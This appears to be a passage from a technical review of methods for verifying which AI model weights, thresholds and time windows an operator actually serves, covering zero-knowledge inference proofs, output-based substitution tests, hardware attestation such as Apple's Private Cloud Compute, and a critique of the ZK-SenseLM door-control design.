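| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 220 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request | Every step of one pass; by default, one token of the answer | Yes |
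| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | Every step of the whole reply | No |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8 MiB | A sample of the steps | By design |

FlashProve's model is the largest, but it uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. Its proofs don't cover the random selection among likely words, and if the operator cuts a reply short, the shorter reply still passes. Sable covers both, but Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak enough information to reveal a secret model's weights, so the system suits only open models for now.

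The overhead of these proofs has fallen considerably. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of the answer. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the answer and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is affordable for a loan decision, but a chatbot operator with millions of daily users would be unlikely to pay that for every message.

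### Proving only a sample

Operators can save money by proving only part of the work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, introduce Sampled Layerwise Proofs, which divide a model into consecutive chunks. The operator first commits to the values that pass between all the chunks. Only then does a random draw determine which chunks it must prove, and it always proves the ones that touch the prompt and the answer. If the draw takes s chunks from M candidates, of which b are false, the chance of missing every false one is

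C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the 70-billion-parameter model, M was 161 and s was 3, so a single false chunk had a 1.9% chance of being in the draw. It would take 160 separate audits of the same fault to reach 95%.

An operator that served an old model whose weights all differed would be much easier to catch, because nearly every chunk would be false and almost any draw would expose it. Detection is harder if the old and new versions differ in only a few layers or in a small adapter, because most chunks are still valid. It is also harder if the operator runs the approved model but inserts false values at one point, chosen to produce the answer it wants.

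The operator must not be able to predict the draw. If the draw depends only on a hash of the operator's own commitments, the operator can fabricate a value, see which chunks are drawn, and start again if the draw would expose the fabrication. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2. They recommend that the verifier supply a random number after the operator has committed, and accept only one set of commitments for each request.

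*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project despite its name, samples the calculations of the ordinary floating-point model, so the operator doesn't have to serve a rounded one. The proof checks that each sampled step is within normal rounding error. At the default settings, an operator could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Song argues that these settings are enough to catch realistic cheating, because sending a request to a smaller or older model makes every step wrong. But an older version that shares most of its layers with the current one might stay under the limit. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and the work of proving rises roughly in proportion.

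### IMMACULATE

A verifier can also sample whole requests. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026) proposes an auditor who poses as an ordinary customer. The operator commits in advance to a full-precision reference model. With every answer, it returns a commitment to the scores its running model gave to the possible next tokens. The auditor then reveals itself and demands a proof of how far those scores are from the reference model's. Rounding errors produce small differences even when the operator is honest. With LLaMA3-70B, the difference exceeded 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.017% of tokens when the operator served the model honestly, 1.7% when it compressed the numbers from 16 bits to 8, and 11% when it substituted the 8-billion-parameter version.

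The audit flags an answer if too many of its tokens differ this much. Guo and colleagues set the limits so that, by their statistical estimate, the audit would wrongly flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. It then caught 42% to 99% of answers from smaller models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from compressed ones. Even a 1% detection rate is useful over many requests. If an operator cheats on a tenth of requests and the auditor checks 3,000 a day, the audit will flag about three answers a day. The proposed rule rejects an operator after four flags in a day. That would happen on at least 30% of days, so the rule would almost certainly reject a cheating operator within a month.

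Honest operators lose less than 1% of their throughput because the slow step, which took 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, runs only for audited requests. In the prototype, this step ran in a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor and produced no zero-knowledge proof. The measured system therefore still relies on trusted hardware, although its designers present it as an alternative to trusted graphics processors.

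IMMACULATE is suited to catching an operator that cheats to save money, because that operator must cheat often to save much. An intruder who wants to open one door needs only one false answer, which a random audit will almost certainly miss. Guo and colleagues also exclude substitutions that raise the operator's computing costs, and they tested only smaller and compressed models as substitutes. An earlier release of the same size, with slightly different safety training, might produce scores much closer to the reference.

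### Which weights, and whether they are still approved

An old commitment stays valid, like the signature on an old Linux package, so an operator can run last year's model and prove the answer against last year's commitment. The verifier therefore has to look up the commitment in the current register each time. Without that lookup, a proof of every step is no better than a sampled one at preventing rollback.

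The operator also shouldn't be the only one to say which commitment belongs to which product. Lim and Yong write that a commitment "binds particular weights, not a marketing name". The hashes in their prototype cover the main weights and some scaling data. They note that a register would also have to fix the tokenizer, the rule for choosing words and the version of the proving software, among other things. Song's commitment also includes hidden system prompts, so an operator can't quietly replace them.

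A basic proof of y = f(x; w) doesn't cover the threshold. If the operator reveals the model's score, the verifier can compare it with the registered threshold without further proof. If the operator reveals only the decision, such as "allow", the proof must also cover the comparison, as it does in the 2025 design that also binds a time window.

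## Servers that attest to the model they run, from 2024

Even the faster proofs take about 40 times as long to produce as the answer, so few operators will prove every reply. Customers can check a service with less computation by comparing its answers with those of the real model, or by having the server's hardware sign a report of what it is running.

### Testing a service from outside

In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses to which customers send their requests) that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so they could compare the endpoints' answers with those of the real models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that the answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints were statistically incompatible with Meta's weights.

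A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two honest copies often answer the same prompt differently, and a single mismatch means little. The test compares whole collections of answers instead. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used a version that calculates

D = S(endpoint) + S(reference) − 2 × S(between)

where S is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token. In the first two terms both answers come from the same collection, and in the last term one comes from each. Suppose two answers from the endpoint match at 12 positions on average, two from the reference also match at 12, and one of each match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two new collections and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times.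 If only 20 of the shuffles give 6 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

A real difference in behavior doesn't prove that anyone swapped the model. Cai and colleagues note that copies of the same model can differ considerably, even at a reputable provider, because providers use different serving software. About a third of the Llama endpoints tested behaved differently from Meta's weights, but the test can't establish why.

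Cai and colleagues consider four kinds of substitute: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy of the right model, a model from another family, and a fine-tuned variant, which someone has trained further. They don't include an older release, though Bruckner lists it among the things a provider might serve to save money. An older release may be about as hard to detect as a fine-tuned variant, since a developer can make a new release by training the previous one further. Most of the experiments used compressed copies, which store each weight in fewer bits, so the results give some idea of how well the tests detect small differences.

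| Test | Result against a compressed copy |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the two versions' writing apart | 49% to 52% correct, no better than guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | It names its family and developer, but gets its size or compression right less than 5% of the time |
| Compare collections of answers, for smaller models | Detects the swap less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate |
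| Set a standard exam | Llama-3-70B scores 78.2% normally and 77.8% compressed |

The same kind of classifier had been about 98% accurate at telling unrelated models apart, and about 80% accurate at telling larger models from smaller ones in the same series. Turning off the randomness didn't help either, because the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models across 100 prompts.

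A dishonest operator can make detection even harder by using the compressed copy for only some answers. Comparing collections of answers worked better on larger models, but when the copy supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test flagged those collections about as often as it would flag honest ones. An operator can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model.

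The most promising software test that an outside auditor can use to detect rollback relies on log probabilities, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Cai and colleagues found them sensitive enough to detect compression and even minor version changes. But the auditor needs a reference copy of the model, and the operator has to release the scores, which it can stop doing. Of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, four released no scores and the other seven released them only for the top few tokens.

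### One-word answers

Bruckner's method, from July 2026, needs only one word from the model at a time. It relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions, on topics such as numbers, colours and animals, in four languages, usually 30 times each. The survey cost $34.44.

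The auditor measures how far an endpoint's answers are from those of a trusted copy and rejects the endpoint if the distance exceeds a limit. With all 40 combinations of question and language, Bruckner could set the limit so that the test wrongly rejected 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 questions, both rates were 10.6%.

In Bruckner's survey, Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers as close to those of an openly available Qwen model as two sets of answers from one model typically are. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers serving the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than in the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. Bruckner doesn't accuse anyone of fraud, because updated weights or openly disclosed compression could explain such differences.

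At a 7.3% error rate, an auditor who checked 1,000 honest endpoints would wrongly reject about 73 of them. The rate of missed rollbacks is probably higher than 7.3%, because Bruckner used all the other models in the survey as substitutes, and most were unrelated to the model under test. An older release of the same model is likely to behave more similarly. The method also needs a trusted copy for comparison. For a secret model, this is usually the developer's own service, which doesn't help if the developer rolled the model back.

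Cai and colleagues conclude that attested hardware is the most robust defense against model substitution. It works even when the old and new models give similar answers.

### How a hardware report comes to cover the weights

A model is too large to run inside the small protected areas of earlier processors, so current systems protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate this machine's memory from the owner of the real one. Recent NVIDIA graphics processors have their own protected memory and an encrypted link to the virtual machine. Cai and colleagues built a service of this kind, and the evidence about the weights accumulates in stages:

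1. The processor measures the firmware, which is the first code to run. Tinfoil's *attestation architecture*, the documentation of a company that runs AI models in protected machines, describes the same starting point.
2. The measurement extends to the core of the operating system, a small startup program and the startup settings.
3. The startup program checks the disk, which holds the software that will run the model, against a checksum in the startup settings.
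4. That software reads the weights and hashes them.
5. It creates a key pair and asks the processor for a report. It supplies the weights' hash, a hash of its public key and the verifier's nonce, and the processor signs them together with the measurement.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware maker's certificate, and compares the measurement and the weights' hash with reference values. It then uses the public key to connect, so it knows that the program in the report is the one answering.

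A common way to extend a measurement is to hash the old value together with the hash of the next component:

mₙ = H(mₙ₋₁ ‖ H(componentₙ))

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. A change to any component therefore changes every later value. If someone alters the disk, the checksum in step 3 no longer matches. If they alter the checksum too, the final measurement changes.

The processor signs the measurement and the weights' hash in one report, but it calculates only the measurement. It takes the hash from the software without checking it against the weights. An operator could therefore write a program that loads last year's weights and supplies this year's hash. The report would have a valid signature and the approved hash, and only the measurement would show that the program was different. A verifier that checks the hash but not the measurement is trusting the operator to supply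 the correct hash.

Even approved software can report the hash of a model it isn't running. This can happen if it hashes the weights on an external disk and then reads them again to load them, because the operator controls that disk and can swap the file between the two readings. The software can prevent this by first copying the weights into protected memory and hashing that copy. Somebody has to read the code to find out which method it uses, so Cai and colleagues require the program that runs the model to be open source. The weights can stay secret. If they do, customers can check whether a product name always goes with the same hash, but they can't tell from the hash whether a change was an update or a rollback.

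Another design builds the expected hash of the weights into the measured software, which loads only weights that match. Tinfoil fixes the hashes of the firmware, system image and weights for its releases. With this design, the verifier has fewer separate values to compare, but every new model needs a new reference measurement. The threshold can go into the measured settings in the same way, or into the signed report beside the weights' hash. If the operator can change the threshold while the program is running, the report covers only its value at startup.

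### Overheads

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, with and without protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Unprotected | Protected | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

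Providers charge by the token and serve many customers at once, so the last row matters most to them. The results are for a small model on a single chip, and the overhead may be higher for a model spread over many chips. Still, an overhead of 3% to 16% is small compared with FlashProve's, which is 70 to 95 times the computation needed to produce the answer.

Hashing the weights adds a delay when the model loads, but not to each request. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at 2 gigabytes per second would take 70 seconds.

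The saving comes at the price of trusting the hardware maker and the hardware's resistance to physical attack. A zero-knowledge proof needs neither.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The largest public example of attested AI is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the models on an iPhone or Mac. Apple designed it to protect users' data, but its checks also restrict which software can answer. *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, describes a public transparency log to which Apple adds the measurements of every software release. Apple can't remove entries from this log unnoticed. Before sending a request, a device checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a release in the log can read it.

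This order prevents a server with unlisted software from ever receiving a readable request, whereas an output test can detect a problem only after the service has answered. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and identified the program that validates the servers' attestations.

Apple promises to publish each release's software within 90 days of logging it or when a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. A release could therefore be in use for weeks before outside researchers can examine it. Dittmar and colleagues point out that researchers also can't rebuild the software from source code to confirm that it matches, because Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds.

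Apple's post leaves unclear whether a device would accept an old release, and gives no expiry date or minimum version for entries in the log. If a release only had to match an entry, every past release would qualify. But Apple also has to approve the code for each server, and could refuse to approve an old release. That might stop an intruder from installing one, provided any earlier approval for the server no longer works. It wouldn't stop Apple, which both operates the service and gives the approvals.

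It is also unclear whether the attestation covers the model's weights. Apple says that the attestation includes all *code* on a server, and that code and "model assets" have the same protection against tampering. That protection should stop someone from altering the weights on the server, but it doesn't imply that the device receives a hash of the weights or compares it with anything.

The requests that Dittmar and colleagues examined specify a model by name, along with an adapter and a tokenizer. Their tests ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. To check whether the model had changed during that time, they repeated some prompts and compared the answers. The answers were the same, even though a new model was announced in January. This is reasonable evidence that the model hadn't changed, but it has the usual weaknesses of an output test.

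The researchers also found a difference between Apple's published code and the live service. The code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use the service. When they overwrote the signature with zeros, the service still accepted the token, so the check appears to be switched off. If a setting controls the check, knowing which code is running isn't enough to know what the code does. The same applies to a threshold that the operator can set separately.

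### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple began to run part of the service on Google servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple's devices still trust only software that Apple has approved.

The attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. A root of trust is the hardware and key on which all later evidence depends. Stealing one vendor's key is therefore not enough to forge a complete attestation. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

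Using roots from two vendors makes a forged report less likely, but it doesn't prevent rollback. If a server is running an old release, both roots can correctly attest to it. Apple also describes the rule in terms of leaks, and serving an old model needn't leak anything, so the rule may not apply to every component that affects which weights run.

Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design for the initial release of its comparable service, Private AI Compute, and said that further attestation would follow. An auditor can find mistakes that a hash check would miss, but a phone can't use a design review to verify which release will answer its request. *OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open system for confidential language models on commercially available hardware.

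### Attesting to a property

A matching hash shows which program is running, but users generally care about what it does. Haldar, Chandra and Franz made this criticism of attestation in 2004, and Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, tested it on a simulation of Apple's service for authenticating photographs. They wrote two server programs that processed photos identically, except that one secretly kept some extra data from each photo. They put both programs' measurements in a simulated log, and the client accepted both. The two programs returned identical files for all 27 test photos, but the researchers could use the extra data to reconstruct a small version of each photo almost perfectly. The experiment shows that an approved program can pass every check of its identity and still misbehave. It didn't use Apple's software and doesn't suggest that Apple keeps such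 data.

One response is to attest to a property of a release instead of its identity. A reviewer the verifier trusts examines the release and signs a statement that it has some property, such as keeping no user data or making errors in at most 2% of the cases it decides. The verifier then accepts any release with a suitable statement, without needing to recognise its hash. This suits an operator that updates its model often or wants to keep its exact version private.

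The usefulness of this approach against rollback depends on whether the properties cover everything that matters. Developers sometimes replace a model because of a flaw that nobody had thought to test for. If the old model meets the same error limit as the new one, its property statement is still true and it still passes. A property statement therefore needs an expiry date or a way to withdraw it, as a signature does. It should also specify the threshold, because the same weights can meet a 2% error limit at a threshold of 0.80 and miss it at 0.60.

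*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) sets out three levels of transparency, according to whether the reviewers are the provider itself, a third party or the wider community. The choice of reviewer matters for preventing rollback because a provider that reviews its own releases can approve a return to an earlier version.

### Why a log doesn't prevent rollback

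Suppose an operator has logged releases 7, 8 and 9, and release 7 loads a model with a known flaw. If the operator restarts a server with release 7, a device that accepts any logged release will send its request to the server. The log has worked as intended, since release 7 is genuine and anyone can look it up.

The log can still help expose the rollback later. Apple's devices, for example, let users inspect transparency records about the servers' software. A user or researcher who sees release 7 in use after release 9 came out can ask why. This may deter an operator that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't protect anyone who relied on the decision, because by then the door has opened or the payment has gone through.

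To prevent rollback, a verifier needs a current list of reference values, which are the measurements and wehis hashes it will accept. Once the registrar removes release 7 from the list, any verifier with the new list rejects that release before sending anything. In Husain and Nguyen's simulation, the client rejected the dishonest program after they deleted its measurement from their log. But they had built the log all at once before the experiment, so it worked like an ordinary list. A real transparency log must keep the old entry, so withdrawing a release requires another signal, such as a later entry that cancels the old one or an expiry date that the device checks.

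| What the verifier checks | Response to release 7 | What the operator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the release is in the log | Accepts it | Run any past release and hope that nobody notices |
| Whether it is on a list of reference values | Rejects it, if the list is current | Supply an old list |
| Whether it is on a list that expires and has a version number | Rejects it once the old list has expired, or at once if the verifier has seen a newer one | Use the old list until it expires, with verifiers that haven't seen a newer one |

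The best arrangement uses both the list and the log, with each version of the list recorded in the log. The verifier uses the current list to decide what to reject. The log makes it harder for a registrar to give one customer a different list that still includes release 7, because a verifier can refuse any list that isn't publicly logged.

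## Model hash, threshold and time window in a single proof, 2025

Akgul and colleagues published ZK-SenseLM in October 2025. The system recognises people and their activity from Wi-Fi signals, and it generates a new zero-knowledge proof for each decision. That single proof covers the model hash, the threshold and the time window. A server's attestation, by contrast, describes the server at one moment, and the operator may be able to change the threshold afterwards.

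### From a Wi-Fi signal to a decision

A person moving through a room changes how radio waves travel between a Wi-Fi transmitter and a receiver. The receiver measures these changes hundreds of times a second at many frequencies. ZK-SenseLM groups the measurements into windows of 128, which span 256 milliseconds at 500 measurements a second. Each window overlaps the next by half, so a new one starts every 128 milliseconds.

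An encoder with 12 to 25 million parameters condenses the window into a small set of features, and a classifier uses them to infer what is happening, such as whether someone is in the room. A policy component combines the result with context, including the zone, the device's state and whether people have consented. It then picks one of four actions: allow, deny, alarm or abstain.

A controller at the site, such as a door controller, checks the proof before acting. If the proof fails, the controller denies the request or abstains, and logs the failure.

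### The statement and the four checks

The proof is about five public values:

- c, a commitment to the features
- h, the registered model hash
- τ, the registered threshold
- t, the time window
- a, the action

The secret data are the raw signal x, the model's parameters θ, the features themselves and a nonce. The controller accepts the action if

VERIFY(π; c, h, τ, t, a) = 1

where π is the proof. This means that whoever made the proof knew secret data that satisfy all four of these checks:

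1. C1, the feature commitment: c is a commitment to the features that the encoder computes from x.
2. C2, version and threshold: Hash(θ) = h, and the threshold used in the decision equals τ.
3. C3, time: the proof incorporates the nonce and a trusted timestamp or window number.
4. C4, the decision: the action follows from the model's scores, the policy and the abstention rule.

A single proof requires all four checks to use the same hidden values. If the operator proved the hash and the decision separately, it could use the current weights for the hash and last year's weights for the decision.

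As with other proofs about committed models, the controller has to take h and τ from its own copy of the register and compare t with its own clock.

### Three attacks on a door

Suppose the ten cases from the earlier example are ten people approaching a door, and the model classifies each of them as authorised to enter. The registered threshold is 0.80. The model is wrong about the seventh person, who isn't authorised and has a score of 0.66. With the current model and threshold, the system abstains and the door stays shut.

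An insider now lowers the sensor's threshold to 0.60. A score of 0.66 is enough, so the sensor produces "allow", but it can't prove that this action is correct. If the proof uses a threshold of 0.60, C2 fails because the controller requires 0.80. If the proof uses 0.80, C2 passes but C4 fails, because the system should have abstained at a score of 0.66.

Next, the insider restores the threshold and installs the older model, which gives the same person 0.86. C4 would pass with the old weights, but C2 fails because their hash isn't the registered one. If the sensor puts the current weights into the proof to satisfy C2, the score goes back to 0.66 and C4 fails. The old model can't open the door even for the first person, who scores 0.97 with either model, because C2 rejects every proof made with the old weights.

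Finally, an intruder records the proof that let the first person in at 23:10 yesterday and submits it at 23:10 tonight. The hash, threshold and action are correct, but the proof uses yesterday's window, so it fails C3 when the controller checks it against tonight's.

### What the tests found

At the registered threshold, coverage was 0.82 and selective risk was 6.9%. Out of 1,000 windows, the system would therefore decide 820, get about 57 of those wrong, and abstain on 180. Akgul and colleagues chose the threshold on data they had set aside for this, by maximising

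U(τ) = F1(τ) − 0.5 × R(τ)

where R is selective risk and F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that takes account of both missed cases and false alarms. They don't report the threshold that resulted.

They compared the system with four other models, which they say used the same registered threshold. Those models had similar coverage, from 0.78 to 0.80, but their selective risk ranged from 8.8% to 12.6%. The worst let through nearly twice the proportion of errors that the system did.

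The 6.9% comes from tests, and a valid proof doesn't show that it holds in a particular building. The system's F1 score was 0.86 in a room it hadn't encountered in training, compared with 0.92 for activities and 0.95 for presence in the ordinary tests. The design lets an auditor ask a site to run a set of test windows and prove the resulting accuracy, but Akgul and colleagues report no trial of this.

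The three attacks tested were lowering the threshold, deploying an older model with looser calibration, and resubmitting earlier proofs. The controller accepted no tampered or replayed actions. Without C2 and C3, the same attacks went undetected.

Akgul and colleagues don't say how many attacks they attempted. They refer to a table for the result, but none of their tables gives the number of attacks. This omission matters less here because two different hashes never match. It would be serious in most other security tests, where an attack that works 10% of the time can still fail 30 times in a row. The variety of attacks is more important, and the tests seem to cover only the simplest form of each. An attacker who runs an old model and reports its old hash is bound to fail. Running the old weights while supplying the current hash would have been a more informative test.

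### Are the proving times plausible?

Akgul and colleagues measured a laptop that made its own proofs, and two small computers that sent that work to a more powerful gateway nearby.

| Device | Proof made on | Windows per proof | Proving time per window | Verification time | Proof size per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Laptop | 1 | 18.5 ms | 1.2 ms | 32.1 KB |
| Laptop | Laptop | 4 | 12.6 ms | 1.3 ms | 20.4 KB |
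| Laptop | Laptop | 8 | 10.9 ms | 1.3 ms | 16.9 KB |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Gateway | 1 | 8.7 ms | 1.1 ms | 30.8 KB |
| Jetson Orin Nano | Gateway | 8 | 5.1 ms | 1.2 ms | 15.2 KB |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | Gateway | 1 | 8.9 ms | 1.2 ms | 31.0 KB |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | Gateway | 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 15.4 KB |

Proving several windows together saves computation but delays the decision. A batch of eight saves about 8 milliseconds of computing per window on the laptop, and the first window has to wait 896 milliseconds for the last one to finish.

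Elsewhere, Akgul and colleagues write that a proof for a short window takes from under a second to a few seconds. The 18.5-millisecond time fits that range, but two seconds would be more than 100 times as long. A new window starts every 128 milliseconds, so the laptop can prove every window at 18.5 milliseconds each, but could prove only about one in eight if each proof took a second.

The closest comparison is with measurements by Lycklama and colleagues, because both projects used the same family of proof systems. Their proof for a model with 15 million weights took 459 seconds and used 72 gigabytes of memory, without any check of the weights. ZK-SenseLM's encoder is roughly as large, but its reported proof used 1.1 gigabytes on a laptop and took 18.5 milliseconds, which is about 25,000 times as fast. The models do different amounts of calculation with each weight, but this is unlikely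 to explain the gap.

Other proof systems are much faster. A rough comparison can be made using the smallest encoder, which has 12 million weights, by counting each of the 128 measurements as one token and assuming that proving time is proportional to weights multiplied by tokens. The DeepProve time comes from a test by Xia and colleagues.

| Prover | Measured proof | Same rate applied to one ZK-SenseLM window |
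|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | 270 million weights, 64 tokens: 270 s | 24 s |
| zkGPT | 124 million weights, about 32 tokens: 21.8 s | 8 s |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens: 803 s | 0.05 s |
| Sable | 32 billion weights, 4,096 tokens: 92.5 s | 0.001 s |

So 18.5 milliseconds isn't impossible in principle. But zkLLM and Sable reached their rates on powerful graphics processors, with models so large that fixed overhead hardly mattered, and with proof methods that ZK-SenseLM doesn't use. A few seconds is more believable for ZK-SenseLM, and it may take even longer.

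The measured proofs may have covered only part of the model. In the gateway arrangement, the device sends compressed features to the gateway. If the gateway never receives the raw signal, it can't prove that the registered encoder produced those features. It can prove only the later steps, where the classifier has at most 600,000 parameters. This would account for some of the speed, but it would also let a device run an old encoder undetected. The laptop has the raw signal, so it could prove everything, but its times are only about twice the gateway's.

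### The missing cost of the hash

Removing C2 and C3, which bind the model, threshold and time, reduced proving time by only 0.3 milliseconds. Such a small difference is plausible for the threshold and the time, which are single values, but not for the model hash as Akgul and colleagues describe it.

C2 requires the hash of all the weights. The exported model is 30 to 80 megabytes. Hashing the smallest version at 2 gigabytes per second, without any proof, would take 15 milliseconds, or almost 2 milliseconds per window even when shared among eight windows.

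Hashing inside a proof takes far longer. Akgul and colleagues chose the Poseidon hash function. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, Poseidon added about 4,900 seconds to the proof for the model with 15 million weights and increased the memory needed from 72 to 547 gigabytes. It added about 50 seconds even for a model with 8,000 weights.

The 0.3 milliseconds is about 2% to 3% of ZK-SenseLM's proving time. Artemis has a similar relative overhead, but it uses a commitment instead of a hash. Even for a commitment, 0.3 milliseconds is very low in absolute terms. Xia and colleagues found that a prover for fine-tuning took about 11.5 seconds per proof, whatever the input length, to show that it had used the committed weights of a 7-billion-parameter model. At the same rate per weight, 12 million weights would take about 20 milliseconds, which is longer than ZK-SenseLM's entire proof.

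One possible explanation is that the software only checks whether a hash supplied by the sensor matches the registered one, without hashing the weights itself. This would take almost no time, but a sensor running old weights could supply the current hash and pass. The reported tests wouldn't have revealed the problem if they always paired the old model with its own hash.

Akgul and colleagues list the weights among the secret data supplied for each proof. Their design therefore doesn't fit the more favourable explanation that the weights are constants in the proof system's equations, fixed when the registrar approves the model. If they were constants, the verifier's key would work only for that model, so binding it would add almost nothing to each proof. The measurements of Artemis are better evidence of the overhead of binding a model.

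### Parts of the model outside the hash

Akgul and colleagues define θ as the encoder, the classifier, the adapter and the policy component, so changing any of them should change the hash. Yet they let each site train its own adapters, and recommend this method because it keeps the registered hash stable. The same hash can't both change with the adapter and stay stable. They explain that the hash of the main model, or backbone, stays the same while the classifier's hash changes, and that the register records the update. But the public statement has room for only one hash, and if that hash covers only the backbone, the door controller can't determine which adapter is in use.

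This matters because the adapters change the classifier and the last two blocks of the encoder, which determine the confidence. In the ten-case example, someone could train an adapter that adds 0.20 to every score below 0.80. The system would then accept the same eight cases it accepted with the older model, including three errors, and C2 would pass.

The simplest remedy is to put a separate hash for each part into the public statement. Song instead uses one commitment to the whole configuration, including the tokenizer, the sampling rule and the number formats. Everything except the weights is small enough for each proof to check in full. A similar commitment could also cover the threshold and the direction of the comparison. The direction needs to be explicit in ZK-SenseLM because Akgul and colleagues call the same number "uncertainty" in one place and "confidence" in another.

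The temperature is another setting that can loosen the system. Before the model turns its raw scores into confidences, it divides them by this number, T. Akgul and colleagues choose T so that the confidences match the real error rates as closely as possible. If a model chooses between two answers, changing T from 1 to another value turns a confidence p into

p′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1/T))

At T = 0.3, the scores of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.61 in the ten-case example become 0.97, 0.90 and 0.82, so all three pass the threshold of 0.80. The two remaining cases reach only 0.66 and 0.57. The system again accepts eight cases and makes three errors, with the registered weights and threshold. Akgul and colleagues don't list T among the model's parameters or say whether it is a constant in the equations. If it is, the verifier's key fixes it.

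It is also unclear which version of the weights the hash describes. Akgul and colleagues write that they register the model and then round it to make it suitable for proofs. A hash of the original model wouldn't match the rounded version in the proof. They also acknowledge that small errors from their approximations may occasionally change the order of the scores. A case just above the threshold in the original model could therefore fall below it in the rounded one.

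### What the proof takes on trust

Akgul and colleagues assume an "honest-but-curious" prover, which follows the protocol but may try to learn things it shouldn't. This assumption is strange for a system meant to stop tampering, because anyone who lowers the threshold or restores an old model probably controls part of the sensor.

The assumption isn't necessary for C2 and C4. A sound proof system prevents even a dishonest prover from proving a false statement. But the proof also depends on outside information, which a dishonest sensor can falsify.

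The signal, for example, could be old. An intruder who controls the sensor could feed it yesterday's recording of an authorised person and make a new proof with tonight's time. Every check would pass, because C3 shows when someone made the proof, or claims to have made it, not when the antenna received the signal. Akgul and colleagues tested a weaker attack, mixing faint old signals into the live ones. The F1 score fell by 0.07 and the abstention rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. The extra abstentions reduce the harm but don't identify the old signals as old.

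The timestamp may be false too. C3 requires a "trusted timestamp", but Akgul and colleagues don't say who issues it. In their tests, the devices synchronised their clocks over the network. If the sensor's own clock supplies the timestamp, an insider could set it forward this afternoon, make a proof of "allow" for 3 a.m. tomorrow, and give it to someone else to use then.

The context also affects the action, but it is missing from both the public statement and the secret data. The action includes the name of the zone, so a controller can reject a decision meant for another part of the building, but it can't check the information about consent or device state that the sensor sent to the policy component. The proof may not cover the policy component either. Akgul and colleagues explain how C4 can include a decision tree, but not how it would cover the small language model that their design allows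 instead.

Song instead assumes a fully malicious provider that holds all the weights and keys, may work with dishonest customers, and can discard a proof and try again as often as it likes. Song sets the number of samples so that such a provider has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing with errors above the permitted limits, even after about 18 billion billion attempts. Akgul and colleagues give no comparable figure.

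### Using a proof twice

The nonce is secret in ZK-SenseLM. The controller neither chooses nor receives it, so the controller can't use it, as a verifier normally would, to check that a proof was made for the latest request. The only public value that changes with time is t. If someone submits the same proof twice while t is still current, all four checks pass both times.

After an authorised employee opens the door and lets it close, an intruder who has copied the proof could reopen the door by sending the proof again immediately, if the controller still accepts t. Akgul and colleagues don't specify how long the controller accepts t. When they prove several 256-millisecond windows together, this period must be longer than one window, because all the windows in a batch share the same t. Eight overlapping windows span 1.15 seconds, and the controller must also allow time for proving and transmission.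 If it accepted t for a minute, the intruder would have plenty of time to resend the proof.

The public statement includes the zone as part of the action but doesn't identify the door. If two doors belong to the same zone, an intruder could also use a proof made for one to open the other at the same moment.

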